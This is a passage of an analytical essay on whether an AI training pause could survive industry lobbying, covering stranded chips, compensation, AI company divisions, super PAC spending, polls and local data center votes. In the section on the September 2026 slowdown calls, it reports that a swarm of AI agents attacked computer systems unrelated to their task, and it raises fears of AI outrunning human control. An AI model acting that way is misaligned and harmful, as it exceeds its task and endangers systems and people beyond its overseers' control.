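A stranded asset is an investment that loses much of its value early because rules or markets change. Climate policy is the best-known cause. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping global warming to 2°C could strand $4 trillion of assets in the fossil fuel industry alone. The big cloud companies' debts and commitments total about the same amount, but the two figures aren't comparable because a pause on training would leave most of them unaffected.

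In their theory of climate politics, Colgan and colleagues assume that an owner's political power rises and falls with the value of its assets, partly because the owner can pay for lobbying and partly because governments avoid harming important assets. If they are right, a climate policy that lasts long enough would weaken its own opponents, which is encouraging for supporters of an AI pause. This could happen much faster with AI chips than with coal plants, which can run for forty years, but only if companies stopped replacing the chips.

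The theory also predicts that people whose property is threatened by climate change will organize in support of climate action. In 2017, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris Agreement. But in a reply, van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that banks and insurers have since abandoned major decarbonization initiatives, that ski resorts have rarely campaigned for climate action, and that highly exposed coastal states keep voting for parties that deny climate change. They don't think anyone has yet explained why. If owners of coastal homes and ski resorts mostly stay out of climate politics, supporters of an AI pause would be unwise to count on help from businesses that unrestricted AI might harm.

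Germany's nuclear utilities failed to stop the phase-out of nuclear power, but they eventually got some compensation. In late 2010 the government had extended the lives of the country's reactors. A few months later, after the Fukushima disaster, it shut the oldest ones and passed a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. The utilities sued. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the state owed some compensation for investments made relying on the 2010 extension, and for electricity quotas that an earlier phase-out law had granted and some owners could no longer use. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total, and they dropped their lawsuits. The last reactors closed in 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

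The payment settled a legal dispute with the utilities ten years after the decision. By then the policy had already survived their opposition, so the payment didn't buy their consent. Germany is also an easier case than AI in some ways. Its newest reactor was more than twenty years old in 2011, and the owners of the remaining plants had up to eleven more years to earn money from them.

However, the utilities fought hard for reactors whose construction costs they had already recovered, because an old reactor is cheap to run and can still make a lot of money. A chip could also keep earning money after accountants write it off in five years, in which case its owner's interest in ending the pause would fade more slowly than the table above suggests.

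### Should governments pay the owners?

Paying companies for what a pause costs them might reduce their opposition. It is also arguably fair, since the companies bought their chips legally and governments often encouraged them to build. Colgan and colleagues think scholars have paid too little attention to compensation within countries. One of their historical examples is Britain, where Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery. The payment helped abolition pass, but it also shows that compensation can go to the wrong people.

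A simple payment would not work well. Suppose the government pays the owners in the example $200 billion at the start of the pause and lets them keep the chips. If they get the pause repealed two years later, they regain $120 billion of value and keep the payment, so they have as much reason to lobby as before. The government could avoid this by buying the chips, or by requiring owners to repay $120 billion if the pause is repealed. Neither would cover the profits investors had hoped to make from future models. Those are too large and speculative for any government to insure, so any scheme would leave companies some reason to lobby.

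Colgan and colleagues note that polluters have an incentive to refuse a deal today if they expect a better one later. AI companies would also hold out if they expected the offer to rise.

The main argument against compensation is that it encourages investors to build the data centers that make a pause expensive. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and would be worth $11 billion without a pause, or $6.6 billion with one. If investors think a pause has a 30% chance, the project is worth $9.7 billion on average and they don't build it. If they expect the government to cover the value lost to a pause, it is worth $11 billion and they do. Taxpayers then carry the risk, and one more owner has a reason to oppose the pause. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the general argument in the 1980s that relief from the effects of new laws works like free insurance, and that investors who have it stop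 taking care to avoid the risk.

The argument against compensating investors for a pause is stronger for AI than for most industries, because AI investors have had plenty of warning. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, and Amodei has called for laws that could block the training of some models.

A cutoff date would answer part of the objection. The government could compensate owners only for chips they bought before a pause became a serious prospect, and tell everyone else that they build at their own risk. The German court did something similar when it protected investments that relied on the 2010 extension. AI companies would find it harder to point to such a promise, since no government has guaranteed that they may train models of any size. They would also dispute the cutoff date at length. A $200 billion payout would be roughly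 seventy times what Germany paid.

Governments could instead compensate those who depend on the industry. For fossil fuels, Colgan and colleagues suggest taking over the pension obligations of failing coal companies, or guaranteeing an income to workers who can't retrain. For AI, governments could cover a town's lost tax revenue for a few years, or the cost of a utility's unused power lines. This would probably cost much less than compensating chip owners and would leave AI companies with fewer allies, though the companies themselves would have just as much reason to oppose the pause.

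## Whether the AI industry would lobby as one

AI companies would lose very different amounts under a pause, and a few might gain. The erosion argument assumes they would form a single lobby, as in the invented example, where all six firms had an equal reason to want the pause lifted. In September 2026, AI company leaders disagreed in public about whether to slow down at all, which is some evidence of how the industry would divide.

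### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In early September an Anthropic employee resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

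Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei was not asking for a pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

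Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, backed him the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Without such an exemption, rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law.

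Other leaders disagreed, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can do so on its own. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia went further, saying "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought Amodei's direction was correct and had already proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, to test models for national security risks.

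On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

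Zuckerberg and Huang signed the same document as Amodei about two weeks after rejecting his plan. They could sign because none of the four commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories also disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies that can't agree on a slowdown may still agree to regulate themselves, and a government looking for an alternative to a pause would find that convenient.

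### What the companies did next

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. On November 30 it announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before its newest models help build their successors. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company can reasonably do less voluntarily than it would accept as a rule for everyone, because waiting alone gives its rivals a head start. But because its own wait is shorter, Anthropic hasn't yet borne most of the burden of the rule it recommends.

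OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities relative to people's, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. The investment writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that they proposed no role for government or means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. OpenAI had also postponed going public, which Altman said would wait until the company could make "confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

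Huang kept making his case in Washington. In the first week of December he briefed two House committees behind closed doors and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee. In his November essay, Amodei endorsed three bills as ways to slow China down. Judging by the title of one, Chip Security, the bills appear to bear directly on Nvidia's business. According to Parekh, the two men have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

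### Money for lobbyists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which is based on the companies' disclosures. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

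The newer companies account for most of the growth. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft stayed at about $6.5 million and $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

These sums are small for the companies. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter. The industry could spend many times more on lobbying if a pause became law, so current spending is a poor guide to how much lobbying a pause would face.

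Lobbying spending is also a poor measure of opposition to regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that their second-quarter lobbying covered cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). POGO noted that some companies favor more oversight, and AI money went to both sides in the 2026 elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

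### Two super PAC networks

Ahead of the 2026 congressional elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The total combines two networks that spent millions of dollars against each other, although the Center, which campaigns against big money in politics, presents it as one industry buying influence.

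Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which formed a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it goes to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

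Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Stan (2026), in The Next Web's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported a higher total of roughly $23 million, with more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him. By Stan's figures, his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, and he still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a critic but did not gain an ally.

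After that, both networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Democrats took both houses of Congress. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

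These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can simply buy a friendly Congress, but weaker evidence about how a pause would fare in its third year. Voters in 2026 were angry about data centers, and candidates could win votes by attacking the industry. But a company that wants an exemption written into a regulation doesn't need to win an election. Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

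### Which companies would gain from a pause

Who gains from a pause would depend on its design. One kind of pause freezes every developer at its present level, so the leader stays ahead. Another sets a single cap for everyone, so rivals can keep training until they reach it. Most of the proposals described in the first section set a single cap, such as the draft treaty's limit on computation.

Suppose that without a pause, the leading developer would make a profit of $25 billion this year, $30 billion next year and $40 billion the year after. A pause saves it $5 billion in training costs, so it makes $30 billion in the first year. If the law freezes every developer at its current level, the leader keeps its lead and continues to make $30 billion a year. If the law instead sets one cap for all developers at the level of the leader's best model, rivals catch up within a year and prices fall,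 so the leader's profit drops to $15 billion a year. The table shows the difference between the leader's profit under each law and its profit without a pause.

| Leader's gain or loss, in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer frozen at its own level | +5 | 0 | −10 |
| One cap at the leader's level | +5 | −15 | −25 |

In the first year the leader would favor either pause. By the third year it would oppose both, and would oppose a single cap much more strongly than a freeze. The figures are invented, and the last column depends on the assumption that better models would have brought in ever higher profits. If profits without a pause had stayed at $25 billion, the leader would gain $5 billion a year from a freeze and have a lasting reason to defend it. But it would still turn against a single cap in the second year.

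Challengers have the opposite preference, because a single cap would give them time to catch up and a freeze would keep them behind. This may be part of why they disagreed about the slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected it and Musk supported it, although neither could know which kind of limit would follow. Anthropic is also a large customer of SpaceX, so a lasting slump at Anthropic would hurt Musk as a supplier even if it helped him as a rival.

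Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run the models. Under a single cap, they would eventually give away roughly what the leading developers sell. That is probably the worst case for a company like Anthropic, especially if the free models came from a country outside the pause. Open-weight developers might welcome such a cap, but they would fight any rule requiring developers to keep control of their models, because nobody can recall a published copy.

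Chipmakers sell to every AI company, so they gain nothing from a pause that freezes one company's lead. As Parekh points out, a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a limit on capability would do so only indirectly, if at all. Amodei suggested both methods in September but now prefers capability limits because he thinks they reward companies for making models safer. If a legislature chose capability limits, Nvidia would have less reason to fight, but fewer large training runs would still mean fewer orders for new chips. Nvidia seems the company most likely to oppose a pause throughout.

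Cloud companies would lose little as long as customers kept their chips busy, but several of them also develop AI models. Google builds models, designs AI chips and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. A pause could hurt its model business while long-term contracts protected its rental business, so Google's executives might disagree about what to lobby for. Microsoft sells other developers' models alongside its own, which may be why Nadella doesn't want those developers to write the rules.

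Investors differ too. A venture capital firm like Andreessen and Horowitz's owns parts of many young companies, whose products tend to improve whenever the best models do, while shareholders in a leading developer might accept a slower race. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and training delay. Investors evidently didn't see these steps as a serious threat to profits, but one morning's trading can't show how they would react to a ban that lasted years.

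### Concern or advantage?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but that nobody should rely on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. Karpf also doubted the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

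Amodei's first essay gives the strategic reading some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so Anthropic was not offering to give up its lead. Capability limits would also suit Anthropic, which already spends heavily on safety research.

Anthropic's positions are more informative when they go against its own interests. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for two things in return: a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Amodei rejected both in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", strongly agreed with him on these points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical reading. Amodei also wants the government to be able to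 block training runs inside companies, including his own. These are proposals rather than sacrifices, and Congress may never take them up, but they go well beyond what a purely self-interested company would need to say.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Brockman signed the White House accord, co-wrote an essay supporting shared limits on AI, and helped fund a network that favors light regulation. These positions would be consistent if he believes that companies should agree on limits among themselves and legislators should stay out of it. In that case, he would support a voluntary slowdown but oppose one required by law.

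A coalition can be effective even when its members have different motives. In the early 1980s the economist Bruce Yandle compared regulation to bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans closed their legal competitors. He argued that rules last when they have both kinds of supporter. A pause backed by safety campaigners and by a company that profits from it could be quite durable, but only while the company keeps profiting.

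### Support in the third year

Amodei opposes a pause even now, and Altman has said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. There is therefore less reason to expect them to support a binding pause in its third year than the headlines of September 2026 suggest.

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The reversal is some evidence that a company's support for restraint fades as the stakes rise. However, the promise bound only Anthropic, so its competitors could overtake it if it stopped. A law that bound everybody would remove that reason for backing out, though not the others.

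Sincere supporters could change their minds as well. Amodei has written that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and he believes that AI can be built safely. In the third year of a pause, he might look at the research and honestly conclude that the pause had achieved its purpose. His company, Anthropic, would by then have a large financial interest in the same conclusion, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he was persuaded by the research or by the money. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November 19, 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but its shareholders can still sell if growth stops.

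On balance, the industry's division makes a pause easier to adopt than the erosion argument suggests, but it does less to protect the pause afterwards. Opponents don't need a united industry, because by Olson's condition a single company with enough at stake will pay for lobbying alone, and Nvidia or Meta could easily afford it. The pause's defenders could also have a rich company backing them, as Public First does, which would solve their free-rider problem for as long as the backing lasted.

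If such a backer changes sides, one side loses its money and the other gains it. According to The Next Web, supporters of regulation outspent opponents in the Bores race by $15 million to about $8 million. If Public First's donors had moved their money to the other side, the opponents would have had about $23 million and the supporters nothing. A pause that depended on an AI company's money could face the same swing in the year the company's interests changed.

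## Whether the public's side is really unorganized

If defenders of a pause can't count on an AI company's money, they have to rely on the public, and the second premise of the erosion argument is that the public is too scattered to help. Political scientists call this kind of interest diffuse, but the word covers four separate claims: many people benefit, each has little at stake, they pay little attention, and they have no organizations. Only the first is plainly true of AI safety. A catastrophe could kill anyone, so everyone benefits from a lower risk, including people who can't vote in the United States and people who aren't born yet.

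Each person's stake may be large. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. If a pause cut each person's risk of death by one percentage point, it would be worth over $100,000 per person, since US agencies typically value a saved life at more than $10 million. That is a hundred times the $1,000 per household in the earlier example. Somebody who thinks the risk is negligible has no such stake. But even $100,000 is far below the $2 billion at which a selfish household would donate $20, so higher stakes don't solve the free-rider problem. Fear may still lead some people to act without doing the calculation.

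Attention and organization are harder to judge, and the evidence on them points in different directions.

### What polls on a pause measure

Polls usually find a majority for a pause, but many of them come from groups that want AI restricted. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Two other surveys come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a safety nonprofit, and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey firm Verasight published its results as *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI rather than a pause, and Labow (2026) reported the results in *Most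 adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Date and sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025, adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |
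| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% for, 25% against |
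| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

The 68% support in the Data for Progress poll is weak evidence of support for a long pause, even though 63% of Republicans backed a bill by two progressives. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Common Dreams did not print the exact question, so it is hard to know which part people liked. The pause could also be short. Sanders and Casar say in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, that it would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A quick government might do that in a year or two, long before anyone knew how to control a superintelligent system.

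The AI Policy Institute's survey is the best test of how wording affects answers because the same people answered every question. Three times as many respondents chose a ban over no regulation as chose a ban over mandatory standards. Yet 82% of all respondents agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is close to a conditional pause. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, so the forced choices are probably a better guide to public opinion.

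The 21% figure is a bad sign for the durability of a pause. Companies that wanted one lifted in its third year could propose safety standards instead of arguing for no rules, and judging by these numbers, most voters would accept. An existing pause might get more support than a hypothetical one, because some people prefer whatever is already in place, but nobody has tested that.

Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed" and gave no argument against a pause. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Legislators may therefore find the China argument more persuasive than their voters do. But few people will tell a pollster that they oppose being careful, and a careful approach need not include a halt.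 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is Amodei's position, not Sanders's.

Poll sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. The campaign group Climate Power announced in November that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, citing an exit poll that Hart Research did for it (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Another group, Demand Progress, released a poll of 1,700 registered voters while it was fighting a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies bypass some federal rules (Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025)).

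Sponsorship doesn't seem to explain the general unease about AI, though. An organization that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, as Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development*. AP-NORC, which had no cause to promote, found a higher share, 64%, the same month.

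### How much voters care

The Bores poll also found, against its sponsor's interest, that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. In January, a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey of 8,559 people had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, but from a very low start.

According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters on election day in November named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else.

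Voters cared more about data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) made a stronger claim about the exit polls, that a majority considered data centers a top issue. Voters can call many issues a major factor, but ranking them requires a choice. If Stigler was right that politicians disregard a majority's weaker preferences, AI's low rank is better evidence of how safe a pause would be than the 68% is.

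Opinion has turned against AI quickly. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same year, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose only from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac, 2026). The share who feel angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026 (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had been improving for two years before they cooled in 2026, so they could presumably improve again.

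Opinion on data centers shifted even faster. In a September 2025 poll cited by Brookings (2026), 44% of people supported building them and 42% were opposed. In early 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% opposed new ones in their own area and 21% supported them.

The people most worried about AI don't seem to be the people most opposed to data centers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Opposition to data centers is higher among the young. By the summer, 70% of people under 30 opposed one nearby, compared with 57% of those 65 and over, according to a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 83% of likely voters under 30 in Pennsylvania opposed data center development. These surveys asked different questions,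 and Gallup found that young adults' views of AI had worsened the most in 2026. Still, the age gap is a reason to doubt that a vote against a data center is usually a vote against AI.

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures and 46 industry losses. In his tracker, the side favoring restrictions won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

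Voters seem to have known what they were voting on. In 13 of the measures, a yes vote meant allowing a data center, and voters rejected it every time. The restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it didn't. The industry's one win, in Harwood, North Dakota, was on a ballot without those words. About 75% of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

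In Wilmington, Ohio, opposition to data centers lasted at least a few months after the immediate threat had receded. The city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

These results don't represent the country. In many places people had to organize to get a vote, so the measures probably came from towns where opposition was already strong. They do show that the public can organize against the AI industry when the harm is local. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups against data centers, with over 525,000 members in total. The average group has about 1,200 members, which is still large by Olson's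 standards, but neighbors can see who turned up to the council meeting. Some of the organizing is also much older than the AI boom's unpopularity. Mahoney's (2026) *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* connects the votes to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years.

### The organizations and their money

Safety nonprofits are the most committed defenders a pause would have, and they depend on a few rich donors. The largest funder of AI safety work has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Donors like these solve the free-rider problem, as Walker found with earlier citizen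 groups.

These donors may also have a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies would have less to give if a pause lowered share prices, even if they still supported the pause. Public First's election spending has the same weakness because it relies heavily on Anthropic's money.

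Dissenting staff at the AI companies bring credibility that campaigners lack. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had previously worked at OpenAI, and Common Dreams reported that several researchers publicly backed his warning. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Hubinger spoke out while still at Anthropic. But he said the risk from present models is low, and a company could quote that against a pause that froze development at the present level.

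The Center for AI Safety showed how widely a campaign can recruit. Its statement against Anthropic was dated November 18, a day before the company's shares began trading. According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. But signing takes almost no effort, and accelerationists who distrust Anthropic would be among the first to oppose a pause.

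Nonprofits can act for the public through lawsuits, which need fewer people than petitions. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. It is too early to say much about their chances. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, so at least one group from that era's consumer movement is still able to sue 55 years later. Public Citizen (2026) also circulates polling on AI and jobs, which suggests that it sees the issue as broader than extinction.

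Unions and churches solved the free-rider problem long before AI. Their members pay dues or attend every week for reasons other than political influence, as doctors did with the American Medical Association. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic in 2025 over pirated books. The same year, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge AI posed to human dignity and labor.

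Parents' and children's groups have already helped defend AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered banning the enforcement of state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Common Sense Media, a children's nonprofit, led a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban, according to its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. This resembles defending a pause more than most of the other examples do, because the groups were protecting existing rules. But the fight lasted only a couple of months and ended in one highly visible vote. By September, Cruz was promoting his new bill and Demand Progress was campaigning again.

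The public's side is therefore organized as of 2026. The more serious doubt is whether these organizations want the same thing.

### Would they defend a pause on training?

The AI researcher David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, thinks most voters already want an AI pause. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argued that voters were objecting to more than power bills and that a pause on AI itself is now popular across the political spectrum. He cited a poll in which 70% of Democrats supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. His election examples fit the argument less well, because both candidates proposed a moratorium on data center construction rather than on AI itself. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after a campaign focused on a moratorium, and New Hampshire's governor, Kelly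 Ayotte, kept her job after calling for one.

Lundry concluded the opposite, that the 2026 election was about the cost of living and data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. Politicians have behaved as if he were right. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Democrats eyeing the 2028 presidential race were avoiding Sanders's call for an AI pause, while midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to embrace ideas such as a data center pause. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Politicians can misjudge voters, but they had strong reasons that summer to find out what voters wanted.

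Research published by Harvard's Salata Institute suggests that cheaper electricity wouldn't be enough to end the revolt, though it might be if Lundry is right. The apparent link between electricity prices and views on data centers fell by about half once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life in the community was nearly three times as important as anything else they measured. Unlike a discount on the power bill, a local veto keeps a noisy building out. Residents of a town that has kept data centers out have most of what they wanted, and no obvious reason to care how large a model someone trains in another state.

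The AI Policy Institute's survey gives Krueger some support. Asked about a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. When the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. Those safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers, but not noise or bills. So about a third of the ban's supporters seem to have been objecting at least partly to unregulated AI, though they were also willing to drop the ban in return for rules.

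A pause on frontier training would do little for most people who are angry about data centers. The buildings could keep running existing models and using as much power and water. This is true even of the plan Krueger calls a "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would switch from making chips that can train models to making chips that can only run approved ones, but the new chips would still need data centers. If a pause also stopped construction, residents would have more reason to defend it, but lenders, utilities and construction firms would join the opposition, as the section on investments explained.

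Companies could use this difference in motives to divide the coalition. Suppose 65% of voters support a pause: 20% because they fear losing control of AI, 20% because of jobs, 15% because of electricity bills and 10% because of children. The companies offer wage insurance, cheaper power and a child-safety law in exchange for ending the pause. If each offer wins over half of its target group, support falls to 42.5%, although nobody has changed their mind about the danger of AI. These numbers are invented, and real people have mixed motives. A worried parent may also distrust the companies too much to accept their offer.

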